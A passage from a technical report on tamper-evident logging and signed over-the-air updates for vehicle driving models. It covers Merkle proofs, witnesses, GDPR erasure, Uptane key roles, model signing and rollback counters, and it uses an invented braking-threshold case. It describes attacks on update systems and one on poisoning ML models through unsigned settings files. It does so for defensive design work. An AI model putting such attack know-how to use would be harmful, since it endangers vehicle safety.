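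Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so 20 levels are enough for 1,048,576. An inclusion proof for a log of one million entries therefore needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, the investigator would need half a million hashes on average, or about 16 megabytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach reported that their tree needed a proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain.

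An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log now, but the company could have rewritten the log earlier. A consistency proof shows that the company has only added entries since an earlier root was recorded. Suppose the investigator noted the root, 62, when the toy log had three entries. To show that the four-entry log extends the old one, the company supplies 93, 34 and 76. The investigator combines 93 with 34 to get the old root, 62, then 34 with 76 to get 83, and finally 93 with 83 to get the new root, 15. If the company had altered entry 2 in the meantime, it would need numbers that produce both 62 and its new root, 90. With a real hash function, it has no practical way to find them. For a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

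Investigators also need to know that they have received every relevant entry. If they ask for all of one car's entries from the first half of November, the company could return nine genuine entries, each with a valid proof, and leave out the tenth. Crosby and Wallach deal with this by labelling every point in the tree with a summary of what lies below it, such as the earliest and latest times. The hashes cover these labels. The company can then skip a branch only if the branch's label rules out a match. The company has to choose the kinds of label when it creates the log, so if it didn't plan for searches by vehicle, it can't later prove that it has returned all of a car's entries this way. The search will also miss any entry filed under the wrong car.

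These proofs only help if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will ever check a certain root, it can tamper with the entries behind it undetected. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor. Website owners can audit certificates for their own sites because they know which ones they ordered, and they have a strong reason to look for others. Car owners don't know which model versions to expect, so auditing would probably fall to regulators, insurers or testing bodies.

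### Attacks that the mathematics leaves open

If somebody deletes the last four entries from a log of 500, the remaining 496 still form a valid log. Under Schneier and Kelsey's method, the attacker lacks the key to write a proper closing record after entry 496, so the missing record should arouse suspicion. However, an untouched log may also stop without a closing record after a serious crash. A counter in a secure chip in the car makes it possible to distinguish the two cases. The counter can only go up, the logging software advances it with every entry, and the chip signs the current value. If the counter stands at 500 and the log has 496 entries, four are missing, although the chip cannot show what they contained.

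The car has to store each entry and advance the counter, and the power may fail between the two steps. If the car advances the counter first, a power cut looks the same as one deleted entry. If it stores the entry first, the log may end with an entry that the counter does not yet cover, and an attacker could replace that entry. Either way, investigators will have to tolerate a discrepancy of one between the log and the counter. A small reserve of power, such as a capacitor, makes this discrepancy rarer.

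A power cut does more harm if the car is already using a new threshold that it has not yet recorded. The car should therefore write "about to load S-317" and confirm that the entry is in storage before loading the file. At worst, a power cut then leaves an entry for a change that never took effect, which the car can correct at the next start by logging what it is actually running.

A company could show different logs to different people by keeping two trees. The regulator's tree would have the threshold at 0.55 throughout, and the engineers' tree would include the change to 0.65. Each tree would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could do this with certificate logs, and that their specification alone does not prevent it.

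The usual defence is to add outside witnesses. Each witness keeps the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Investigators then accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are ten witnesses and seven must sign, two conflicting logs would need 14 signatures, so at least four dishonest witnesses would have to sign both. Crosby and Wallach describe simpler alternatives, in which auditors compare the roots they have received or the operator publishes each root somewhere public, such as a newspaper.

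*Destroying the device.* Fire or deep water can destroy the car's log along with its secure chip. As a precaution, the car can regularly deposit its 32-byte root hash with another party. If another copy of the log survives, the deposited root shows whether that copy is genuine. The log can't be recovered from the root, so the car needs to upload the entries too.

A deposit protects only the log entries made before it. If the car makes one every midnight and crashes at 18:42, no record outside the car covers the last 18 hours and 42 minutes, which probably matter most. Schneier and Kelsey let designers set the frequency of contact according to how often they expect break-ins. For changes to driving software, a deposit immediately after every change of configuration makes more sense than a fixed timetable. Such changes are rare and the message is tiny, though a car in an underground garage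 would still have to wait for a signal.

Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that untrusted machines store one another's latest hashes, so that a forger would have to alter several logs at once. Cars could do this when they are near each other. But a manufacturer controls the software in all its cars, so swapping hashes between cars of one brand would do little to expose a dishonest manufacturer.

### Who should run the log

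The cheapest option is for the manufacturer to run the log. The company already has most of the records, and it can log confidential test results without showing them to a competitor. Speed is not an obstacle, because a million cars writing ten entries a month would produce about four entries a second, and Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 signed events a second on one processor core.

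A company that holds the entries, the signing key and all the old roots could rewrite the log the night after a crash and produce valid proofs for the new version. Giving a regulator the signed root at regular intervals would prevent most such rewriting and take very little effort. If the company did this every Friday, it could rewrite only the entries made since the last Friday without being caught. It could still withhold the entire log, but everyone would know that it had.

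An independently witnessed log leaves the manufacturer with less control. *Transparent and secure vehicular communication protocols* (Trabucco, Ferretti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for a research project called FuSeCar. Several developers compile each release separately and must all produce identical files. Outside validators then repeat the compilation from the source code. If their result matches, the company's administrators submit the release to a group of witnesses, who must agree before they add it to a shared log. The log's blocks are linked in both directions, so a car can verify a jump from an old release to a recent one without downloading everything in between. The witnesses also add signed timestamps, which let a car with a reliable clock detect when someone sends it an out-of-date copy of the log.

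This arrangement makes secret releases much harder. Cars look for updates in the shared log, so a special version for one customer or one police force would have to appear there. A thief who stole one developer's key could not publish anything with that key alone.

However, the design was not made for machine-learning models. With NVIDIA's compiler, an honest company and an honest validator could build different files from the same model, so they would have to fix the compiler's choices in advance or agree on another test. Validators would find it even harder to repeat the training. Validators also see the company's source code, which Trabucco and colleagues accept for the sake of transparency.

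An optional feature uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the facts behind it, to show that enough authorised developers approved a release without identifying them. This protects developers from threats and bribery, but an investigator would need a separate record of names to find out who authorised a change to a model. The shared log also covers only releases, so it could prove that S-317 existed on 30 October but not that a particular car was running it on 12 November. The design comes without measurements, and it doesn't resolve the problem that witnesses whom the manufacturer selects and pays may not be very independent.

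A blockchain spreads the job further, to everyone who keeps a copy of the ledger. They all follow the same rules for agreeing on each new block of entries, and each block contains the hash of the one before. On a large public blockchain, a manufacturer would find it extremely difficult to change an old entry, and nobody would have to appoint witnesses.

In their preprint *A Distributed “Black Box” Audit Trail Design Specification*, Falco and Siegel (2020) propose a system of this kind for cars. The car's computers (ECUs) share a distributed hash table, which splits its contents among several machines and may need only one or two kilobytes on each. Falco and Siegel chose this over a blockchain on every ECU because even a reduced blockchain program takes up about a megabyte, which is too much for many small ECUs. A more powerful computer, such as the one behind the dashboard screen, hashes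 the whole table and records the result on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The manufacturer compares that hash with a library of approved software combinations, and a mismatch could lead to a service notice, an emergency update or immobilising the car.

The proposal would give outsiders a dated fingerprint of the car's software that the manufacturer could not later change. But the ECUs erase their stored values once the central computer has made its hash, so the fingerprint may show that something changed without showing what. Falco and Siegel also include the date and time in each ECU's hash, so the same software produces a new fingerprint every time, and the manufacturer would have to recompute the library's approved values for each report. The preprint contains no test results.

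A public blockchain also limits how many entries can be recorded. Andreica, Musuroi and colleagues, in *Blockchain Integration for in-Vehicle CAN Bus Intrusion Detection Systems*, designed a system that records reports of possible attacks on cars. From the fees they measured on a simulator and Ethereum's capacity at the time, they calculated that the network could accept about 12 routine reports a second, or roughly a million a day. A fleet of a million cars filing one report each per day would have used the entire network. Ethereum's capacity may be different now, but a manufacturer doesn't need to record each entry separately. It can use a method called anchoring, in which it gathers a million entries into a Merkle tree and puts only the root on the blockchain, in a single transaction.

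A blockchain that holds only roots serves the same purpose as a newspaper notice or a regulator's file of deposits. The entries, proofs and auditors must exist elsewhere. For most manufacturers, a log of their own with several independent witnesses would give nearly the same protection with fewer complications. An occasional public anchor could be worth adding to guard against collusion among the witnesses. This judgement rests on the designs, because neither the FuSeCar design nor the black-box preprint reports results from working vehicles.

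### False entries and missing ones

All these constructions protect an entry once it is in the log, but they can't ensure that it is true. If the braking release manager writes "no overall change in missed pedestrians" without having run a test, the hash chain will preserve the statement, the Merkle tree will prove that it is in the log, and honest witnesses will sign the root. The log will also preserve the wrong time from a sensor or the wrong version from an ECU.

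A false entry in a protected log can still help an investigator, because the manager cannot later replace it with a better lie, and the test files, staff emails and computer bills from the same week may contradict it. An entry with the hash of a full test report is harder to fake than one containing only the word "passed", because someone would have to invent the whole report before the release rather than after the crash.

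Missing entries are harder to detect. A counter reveals deleted entries, but not events that were never logged. If a technician changes a threshold with a tool that bypasses the logging software, the chain, the counter and the root all remain valid.

Carmakers could borrow a partial remedy from certificate logs. Laurie and colleagues aim for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. A car could similarly refuse to load a model or a threshold file without an inclusion proof for its release entry. This would work for releases, provided the checking program was itself intact, but not for anything else that belongs in the record, such as a complaint that never reached the file or an engineer's objection in a meeting.

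Comparing two records from different sources can also reveal a missing entry. If a car's manifest contains the hash of a file that has no release entry, somebody has skipped a step. A car can also log an entry at every start, even when nothing has changed, so that three weeks without an entry from a car in daily use would be noticeable. Neither method reveals what the missing entry would have contained, and neither helps if the same person leaves the same fact out of both records.

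### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

A vehicle's log is often personal data. Its entries can show when a car was in use, and the car's identification number can usually be traced to its owner. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask a company to erase their data in many circumstances, and a company must not keep the data longer than it needs to. If a company deletes an entry from a hash chain to comply with these rules, it breaks the chain.

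The European Data Protection Board, a body of European privacy regulators, says in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that a company cannot justify breaking data protection law by pointing out that its technology makes deletion impossible. Encrypting or hashing personal data does not take it outside the law either. Andreica and colleagues' system illustrates the conflict between permanent records and deletion. It writes each vehicle's identification number to the blockchain, and its code is meant to ensure that nobody can ever alter or remove it.

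The main remedy is to keep the personal data outside the log. The company stores the record in an ordinary database and puts only a salted hash in the log:

c = H(salt ‖ record)

The salt is a long random number that the company keeps secret. While the record and the salt exist, an investigator can hash them together and check the result against the log. If the company later erases both, c stays in the log and investigators can still verify the rest of it, but nobody should be able to connect c with a person.

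The salt is essential because identification numbers are easy to guess. Someone who already knows a car's model, year and factory may have only a six-digit serial number left to find, and an ordinary computer can hash all million possibilities in about a second. The EDPB warns that hashes without a salt or a secret key are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.

Erasing a record's decryption key can have a similar effect to erasing the record, but Schneier and Kelsey's method does not allow this for a single entry. The server can derive every key from A_0, so to make one entry unreadable it would have to erase A_0 and lose access to the entire log.

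The remedy is only partial, because the EDPB still counts the salted hash as personal data while the original exists. It also wants whichever method a company chooses to work in practice. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports a stricter recommendation that companies keep personal data off the blockchain if no technical solution can guarantee the right retention period. The law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for not explaining when hashing or encryption might make data truly anonymous.

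The guidelines also favour a different kind of blockchain from the one in the black-box proposal. Falco and Siegel want a large public blockchain because a small private one would be easier for an attacker to control. The EDPB tells organisations to prefer blockchains with controlled membership, where it is clearer who is responsible for the data. A ledger shared by rival carmakers, insurers and regulators might address both concerns, and it would closely resemble a witnessed log.

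Much of the conflict disappears if the company keeps two logs. Release entries describe software and contain little personal data beyond the approver's name, which the company can replace with a staff number. They can go into a permanent log with outside witnesses. Vehicle events go into a private log with a fixed retention period, and only salted hashes or roots leave the company. Keeping two logs also makes mistakes easier to handle. The company can usually correct a wrong entry by adding a new one and leaving the old one visible, as an investigator would prefer.

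After a crash, a company could destroy evidence by deleting the car's record and its salt, then claiming that the owner had requested the erasure. The log would prove that a record had existed but not what it contained. GDPR makes an exception to the right to erasure for data needed for a legal claim, so the company should suspend deletion for any car involved in a serious crash. It should also log each erasure, with the reason and the name or staff number of whoever ordered it.

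Crosby and Wallach describe a way to check that routine deletion removes only entries the company doesn't have to keep. The company marks the entries it must keep, and the tree carries these marks upwards with its other labels. When the company deletes a branch, it keeps the hash and label at the top, which prove that the branch contained no marked entries. In one test, they deleted 98 per cent of the entries and could discard 95 per cent of the tree. Auditors must finish checking the older roots before the deletion, because the company can't produce some of the proofs afterwards. The method also relies on somebody marking the right entries when they are written, probably months before anyone knows that the car will crash.

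## How signed update systems decide what a vehicle may install

When a car's log shows that it loaded a dangerous file, an investigator needs to know what checks the file had to pass before the car accepted it. If an attacker can install a braking model with one stolen key, the manufacturer's signature on that model is weak evidence that the manufacturer sent it.

### Why one signature is not enough

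Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard, published in 2023, describes the attacks that an update system should expect. Most require only control of part of the network, either between the manufacturer and the car or inside the car, and involve no malicious software.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Does a valid signature on the file stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Copies the update on its way to the car | No, this takes encryption |
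| Blocking | Drops the car's requests or slows the download to a crawl | No |
| Rollback | Sends an old version with known flaws | No, the old signature is still valid |
| Freeze | Keeps sending the last update, so that the car never learns of a newer one | No |
| Mixing versions | Gets the car to install genuine files that do not work together | No, each file has a valid signature |
| Endless data | Sends data until the ECU runs out of storage | No, the ECU fills up before it can check anything |
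| Malicious software | Sends a file of the attacker's own | Yes, unless the attacker has the key |

Mixing old and new files is a particular danger for driving models. In the invented pedestrian case, the company wrote settings file S-317 for model P-88. Suppose it later releases a model that gives lower scores, along with a matching braking threshold of 0.50. An attacker who blocks only the new threshold leaves the car using the new model with the old threshold. Both files are genuine, but together they make the car brake too late.

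Relying on a single key also means that anyone who steals it can sign anything. The company then has no safe way to tell its cars to stop trusting the key, because the thief could sign the same kind of message. In *Uptane*, the 2016 paper that introduced the design, Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues named 17 organisations and projects whose software servers attackers had broken into, including Microsoft, Adobe and Debian. They assumed that more break-ins would follow and tried to limit what an attacker could gain from each.

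### How Uptane divides the authority to sign

Uptane builds on The Update Framework (TUF), an earlier design for ordinary software downloads. TUF splits the signing among several roles and can require more than one signature for each. It also lets the company replace keys, and it keeps the most powerful ones offline, on devices that the update server cannot reach. Each role signs a small file of metadata, which is information about the updates:

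- *Root* lists the valid public keys for every role, including its own, and the number of signatures each role needs.
- *Targets* lists the files that cars may install, with the size and hash of each. It can delegate part of this work, for example by letting a brake supplier sign for brake software.
- *Snapshot* lists the current version of every Targets file, so that an attacker cannot combine a new list with an old one.
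- *Timestamp* identifies the latest Snapshot file, which tells a car whether anything has changed.

Uptane has two servers, each with its own set of these roles. The Image repository holds the software and gives every car the same information. People manage it and sign its Targets files with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or once a month. The Director repository chooses which software each car should install. It has to answer cars at any hour, so an automated program signs its instructions with online keys, which anyone who breaks into the server can use.

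A car that makes the full set of checks installs a file only if both repositories have signed for it. An attacker who takes over the Director can therefore instruct cars to install only files that people have already approved, while one who steals an offline key can sign a malicious file but cannot instruct a car to install it.

An update begins when each ECU in the car signs a report containing its serial number, the name, length and hashes of its installed software, any attack it has detected, and the latest time it can verify. The report also includes a number that changes every time, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. One ECU, the Primary, collects these reports into a vehicle version manifest and sends it to the Director. The Director compares the manifest with its own database of the car's parts, works out which new files are compatible, and signs an order naming the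 file each ECU should install.

These reports could give an investigator a signed history of the software in each ECU. Uptane's deployment guide recommends that the Director store every manifest and record which files it chose. It also recommends letting the Director's program add records to the database but not change or delete them. However, the guide advises deleting each signed order once the car has downloaded it, to save space. A company that wants a useful audit trail should keep these orders, because they are small and are the best evidence of what it told the car to install.

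The strength of an ECU's report as evidence depends on the type of key used to sign it. Uptane allows an ECU to use a symmetric key, which is faster, but the manufacturer also holds that key and could forge reports, as with Schneier and Kelsey's logs. If the ECU uses a public-private key pair instead, only the ECU can sign its reports, as long as the manufacturer kept no copy of the private key when it built the car.

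*zk-ScalHard* (2026), which calls Uptane the current industry standard, criticises the manifest because its size and the server's checking work grow in proportion to the number of ECUs. This load looks manageable. If each report is 500 bytes, a car with 100 ECUs sends 50 kilobytes, and the standard allows it to send only the changes. If a million such cars reported once a day, the server would have to check about 1,200 signatures a second, which a few ordinary machines could do.

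### What the car checks before it installs anything

In full verification, an ECU takes these steps:

1. It loads the current time from a source that it can verify.
2. It checks the Director's Root, Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets files, in that order. Each file needs enough valid signatures, an expiry date in the future, and a version number no lower than that of the copy the ECU already has.
3. If the Director has ordered nothing new, the ECU stops.
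4. Otherwise, it checks the Image repository's four files in the same way.
5. It finds the ordered file in both Targets lists and compares the entries. The length and hashes must match, and so must the hardware type and release counter if the company uses them. The counter must not be lower than before.
6. It computes the hash of the file itself, and installs the file only if the result matches the lists.

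The version numbers and the release counter prevent rollback attacks, though a company can still return to an earlier version on purpose by using its offline keys. The Snapshot file makes it harder to mix versions, and the expiry dates limit freeze attacks. For example, the Director's Timestamp file might expire after a day. An attacker could replay an old "nothing new" message until then, but afterwards the car would detect that the file is out of date. The attacker could still block the new update and keep the car on its old software.

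These checks depend on an accurate clock. An attacker who sets the clock back can make expired files look valid, while setting it forward makes the car refuse every update because valid files look expired. Uptane's guide advises against using GPS as the time source because attackers often fake its civilian signals. The verified time in each ECU's report also tells an investigator the earliest time the ECU could have written it.

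Replacing a stolen key requires a new Root file with enough signatures from both the old and new sets of keys. The car must process every version of the Root file in order. A car that has spent two years in a garage can therefore catch up on several key changes without trusting an unverified key.

Metadata alone cannot stop some attacks. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend giving ECUs spare storage, so that an ECU still has a working copy of its software if an attacker sends it endless data. They also recommend that the Primary broadcast the metadata to all ECUs at once, which makes it harder to give different ECUs different instructions.

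*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* cites Boureanu's mathematical proof of security properties of Uptane 2.0. The proof is symbolic, meaning it assumes the cryptography is unbreakable and covers only the messages. It applies to the design, so a carmaker's implementation may still contain mistakes that attack tests would have to find.

Many ECUs are too slow or have too little memory for full verification. Uptane lets them use partial verification, in which the ECU checks the time and the Director's Targets file but ignores the Image repository. This takes one signature check and one hash for each installation. But an attacker who has the Director's key and can send messages inside the car can make such an ECU install malicious software. The ECU also has no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air, because it does not process new Root files.

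Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for every ECU that matters to safety. A computer that can run a driving model can easily do this, but the small controller that applies the brakes may not be able to. If an attacker replaces that controller's software, the controller could ignore the driving computer's commands, however well the company has protected the model.

### What an attacker gains from each key

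The table combines the analysis by Kuppusamy and colleagues with the rules of the current standard. It applies to a company that follows the main recommendations, including release counters.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The network, but no keys | Block updates or let only some through | The car's next report shows a partial installation |
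| The Director and its online keys | Order harmful combinations of genuine files; install anything on ECUs with partial verification, given access to the car's internal network | ECUs with full verification refuse files that the Image repository has not signed |
| One supplier's signing keys | Sign malicious files for that supplier's ECUs | The Image repository must publish the file and the Director must order it |
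| The same supplier's keys and both servers' online keys | Install anything on that supplier's ECUs | Other suppliers' ECUs still refuse malicious files if they use full verification |
| The Image repository's main Targets keys and both servers' online keys | Install anything on any ECU in the fleet | Nothing in the update system |
| Enough Root keys for both servers | Replace every other key and postpone expiry dates | Nothing in the update system |
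| One ECU's key | Send false reports about that ECU | The Director's record of what it ordered |

An attacker who steals the Image repository's Targets keys but does not control the Director gains little at first, because the Director has not instructed any car to install the forged file. However, the Director's database must be updated when new files are released. If the company unknowingly copies the forged entry into it, the Director itself will instruct cars to install the file. Uptane's guide treats the theft of these keys as far more serious than a break-in at the Director.

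The guide therefore suggests requiring several keys for the most powerful roles, such as five of eight for Root and three of four for Targets on the Image repository. Suppose a thief has a 1 in 100 chance of getting any particular key, and the thefts are independent. The chance of getting at least three of four is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

or about 1 in 250,000. In practice the thefts may not be independent, because several key holders might fall for the same trick or leave their keys in the same safe.

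For suppliers' roles, the guide's minimum is any one of two keys, so the supplier has a spare if it loses one. But a thief then has two keys to try to steal, which raises the risk to about 1 in 50. One person could also approve a release alone. The guide recommends requiring more keys where more ECUs are at risk, and that should certainly apply to a supplier of braking models.

Requiring more keys does not protect the Director's Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets roles, because their keys are all online and someone who breaks into the server can use every one of them. The guide recommends keeping the Director's Root keys offline.

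After a break-in, the company uses the offline Root keys to replace the stolen ones. Uptane's guide still recommends bringing the cars into a workshop to inspect them and to replace the keys on ECUs with partial verification, which cannot be done remotely. Choosing a cheaper controller that supports only partial verification could therefore lead to expensive workshop visits for a fleet of a million cars.

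### Putting models, thresholds and switches under the same control

Uptane lets a company put code, data or both in an update file, so the company can package a driving model, its thresholds, its calibration and the code that prepares its input as one file with one hash. An attacker then cannot deliver the model while blocking its thresholds. If the parts have to run on different ECUs, the company needs another safeguard, because Uptane does not guarantee that a group of updates will succeed or fail together. The guide suggests that one ECU check whether all the others are ready and trigger the switch only if they are.

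For models made of many files, the Open Source Security Foundation published a common signature format in June 2025. The format lists the hash of every file in the bundle, including settings, and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, also recommends a single signed list in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), because files signed separately can become inconsistent with one another.

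Leaving files out of the signed bundle is risky. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and settings around a model, which developers often change after signing the weights. The weights still pass their check. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack. The paper does not cover vehicles, but a braking threshold in an unsigned settings file would have the same weakness.

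Uptane checks files before installation, but someone with a workshop tool could change them afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking again just before loading the model into memory. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing a 28-megabyte model like the one on Zhu and colleagues' shuttle would take about 0.06 seconds. A 4-gigabyte model would take 8 seconds, a long wait for a driver who has just started the car. The Coalition suggests hashing large files in pieces, which several processors can do at once. Ideally, the program would hash the copy already in memory, because an attacker might swap the file on the disk after it is checked but before it is loaded.

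A signature check does not cover changes the car makes to the model afterward. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem in large language models, where the version that runs may be a quantized (rounded) copy of the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model again after every such change. A carmaker should therefore compile the model for each chip before release and sign the compiled files, because a model compiled in the car would have a hash that nobody had approved.

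Remote switches are harder to control because companies want to use them quickly. Uptane calls such instructions "dynamic directions" and lets the Director send them either by signing a small settings file that the Image repository never checks or by adding them to a custom field in its Targets file. Either way, someone who breaks into the Director can change settings even on ECUs that would refuse malicious software. For ECUs that matter to security, the guide recommends putting the instruction in the Image repository's metadata, signed with the offline keys, even though this makes changes slower.

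Investigators may also miss a change to the custom field, because Uptane requires an ECU to report the name, length and hashes of its software, but not the contents of this field. If a company used the field to change a braking threshold from 0.55 to 0.65, the car's version report could be identical before and after.

A company could keep some of the speed by approving the choices in advance. The signed bundle would list the permitted settings, such as thresholds of 0.55 and 0.65, and the Director could only choose between them. An attacker could then pick the worse of two tested settings, but could not effectively disable emergency braking by setting the threshold to 0.99. The company might also want to turn off a faulty feature within minutes, without collecting several offline signatures. That is reasonable for an optional feature such as automatic lane changes, but riskier for emergency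 braking, because an attacker who turned it off across the fleet could do a great deal of harm.

Uptane can also require more than one approver, through either a signature threshold or a multi-role delegation. With a threshold of three of four keys, any three holders can approve a release, so the person responsible for safety might be left out. A multi-role delegation requires every named role to sign the same metadata. For a driving model, these roles could be the team that built it and a separate safety team.

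In the invented case, only the braking release manager approved S-317. If a safety engineer had also been required to sign, the engineer might have asked for results from night tests, or might have signed without reading anything, which the car could not detect. A signature identifies a key, not a person, so an investigator can find out whom to question only if the company records who held each key and when.

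### Protecting the model before it reaches the update system

The Uptane standard does not cover break-ins at the systems where a company builds its software. If someone adds malicious code before the company signs a release, Uptane will deliver that release to every car as usual. The earlier stages can be protected with attestations, which are signed statements about single steps of production, for example that a certain program produced a file from certain inputs. An attestation under SLSA, a widely used specification, records who or what built the file, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of the components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

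Another framework, in-toto, checks the record of each step against a signed plan that names the people or machines allowed to carry it out. For a driving model, the steps might be labelling, training, compiling and testing. If the training record ends with one hash for the model and the compiling record begins with another, the model changed between the two steps, and the check fails.

A small ECU could not store and check all these records. *Securing Automotive Software Supply Chains* (Moore, Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024) describes Scudo, a system that moves most of this work to the company's servers. One server makes the full check when the Image repository receives a file, another when the Director selects it, and a third when the gateway sends it out. Each server signs a short summary, and the car checks only the summaries.

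Moore and colleagues tried this with Toradex, which makes small computers for medical and industrial equipment. A server took 1.33 seconds on average to run each full check, and checking the summaries added 0.21 seconds to the update on the device. The metadata made up about half a per cent of the download. The devices were not in cars, though Moore and colleagues consider them similar to ECUs. The trial covered ordinary software, not the training of a model.

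Scudo works as long as at least one of the three servers is honest. The car cannot tell whether a summary reflects a real check, so it will accept the file if all three servers send false summaries. Using separate servers is a good defence against a hacker who breaks into one of them, but it does much less to restrain a manufacturer that runs all three. *Uptane Community Endorses Scudo as Automotive Software Supply Chain Security Solution* (DeLong and Sirish, 2023) announced that members of the Uptane project had accepted Scudo by a simple majority. The Uptane standard does not require it.

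Companies that publish models for download have been quicker to sign them than users have been to check the signatures. NVIDIA has signed every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which concerns data centres, reports that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand. A carmaker that starts from another company's model would need to check that company's signature when the model arrives, because Uptane covers only delivery from the carmaker's own servers to the car.

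Signing now also extends to training datasets, which *Sentry* (2025) authenticates along with models. Standard lists of a model's components can include its datasets, software and settings. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each item on such a list as declared, inferred or unresolved. An investigator would want this distinction because a supplier's statement about its training images is weaker evidence than a hash of the images.

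Some of these systems use Sigstore, which replaces long-lived signing keys with temporary ones tied to a person's login. This leaves no permanent key to steal, though a thief might be able to sign with a stolen login. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, so an outsider could confirm when someone signed a model. Carmakers may not want to reveal their release schedules this way. The model signing format also works with a private copy of Sigstore, but the manufacturer would then be running its own log again and would need outside witnesses to make the dates convincing.

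### Correctly signed and still unsafe

A valid signature proves only a file's origin and integrity, so a correctly signed model may still drive unsafely. The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. It treats every signed statement about a model as a claim by a named party, whether the statement concerns the file's hash, how the model was built or its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, and the reader has to decide whether to believe that party. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* adds that a build attestation should not count as proof of human authority either, since an automated system can sign a build that no person has reviewed.

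S-317 could have passed every check described here. Even if three of the four key holders sign it, the build records are complete, the Director orders it for the right car, and the braking software verifies its hash on loading, the car still starts to brake at 6 metres instead of 18. The signed test result, "no overall change in missed pedestrians", may be true, because it averages day and night. Bad training data would get through in the same way, because the training record would contain an accurate hash of the bad images.

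A test result would be more credible if an outside laboratory signed it. The Coalition's scheme lets other parties add claims about a model, and a car could reject any braking model that lacks a claim from an approved laboratory. This requirement would delay urgent repairs, and its value would depend on the quality of the laboratory's tests, since a laboratory that tested only in daylight would probably have approved S-317 too.

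## Staged release and return to an earlier version

Once the company in the invented case understood the crash, it would probably want to restore the old braking threshold. This may be difficult because a secure car rejects old software to prevent rollback attacks. MITRE's *TID-216*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes one such attack, in which a group called BlackTech downgraded Cisco firmware and then used the old flaws to insert its own code. The car needs a way to distinguish an attack like this from a recovery rollback, in which the manufacturer returns to an earlier version after a faulty update.

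### How a car refuses old software

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes the one in Jetson computers, which is made of hardware fuses. Software can burn a fuse, changing it from 0 to 1, but nothing can change it back. At each start, the computer compares the number in the software with the number in the fuses. If the software's number is lower, the computer aborts the start. Otherwise it loads the software, and if the software's number is higher, it burns more fuses to match. A counter in ordinary memory would be much weaker. MITRE warns in its list of common weaknesses that an attacker could lower such a counter to let old versions in, or raise it to block future updates.

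In *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, Ban recommends a security counter that is separate from the version number and rises only when a release fixes a security flaw. Suppose versions 7 and 8 of a driving package both have a counter value of 3, while version 9 fixes a security flaw and has a value of 4. A car can go from version 8 back to version 7, but after its counter reaches 4 it can't return to either. In the invented case, S-291 and S-317 could share a value because they differ only in a threshold, so the car would accept either.

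### Ways to allow a deliberate return

The simplest way to return to an earlier version is to issue its content as a new release, as AUTOSAR's rule on version numbers already requires. Under Uptane, staff use the offline keys to give the old file a higher release counter. Uptane's guide describes this as cumbersome but better than never raising the counters, which would let anyone who broke into the Director choose an obsolete version.

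Reissuing an old version under a higher number brings back its flaws. If version 9 closed a security hole but introduced a bad model, reissuing version 8 as version 10 would reopen the hole. The company would instead have to combine the old model with the repaired code, which it may never have tested together. It can often avoid this problem by releasing security fixes separately from changes to driving behaviour. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend small, frequent updates for a similar reason, since a large release makes it harder to find the change that caused a fault.

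The manufacturer could instead sign a permission to install one old version within a limited time. The permission would specify the ECU, the version to be replaced, the hash of the old version, an expiry time and a number that the ECU accepts only once. A day might be a reasonable limit, as it is for the Director's short-lived files in Uptane. The limit should apply to installing the old version, not running it, or the car might not start the next morning. If the counter is stored in fuses, the start-up program also needs a protected record of the exception, because the old version will fail the comparison with the counter at every start. This makes the start-up program more complicated and gives attackers another target.

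A third option is to wait before raising the minimum version. Ban advises raising it only after the new software has completed a test run and passed a health check, which may require a second restart. Android's developers give two rules for devices that store two copies of their software. If a device returns to an earlier version only when an update fails, as Android does, it should raise the minimum only from a copy it has marked as successful. If a different operating system also allows a return at other times, the device should set the minimum to the highest value that still lets every usable copy start. The second rule lets the device return to an earlier version for longer, but the device has to verify every copy each time it starts, which may slow startup.

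MITRE's *MID-030* also describes an automatic method: the chip raises the minimum version it will accept once a new version has loaded and passed its authenticity and integrity checks. A correctly signed model that drives badly would pass these checks, and the car could no longer return to the earlier version.

Waiting leaves the car open to rollback attacks, and even a day may be too long if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability that a release fixes. For most releases, though, waiting until the trial period ends seems the best default, with a reissue for faults that appear later. The time-limited permission is harder to justify, except perhaps for a few cars under test.

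### Two storage slots and a trial start

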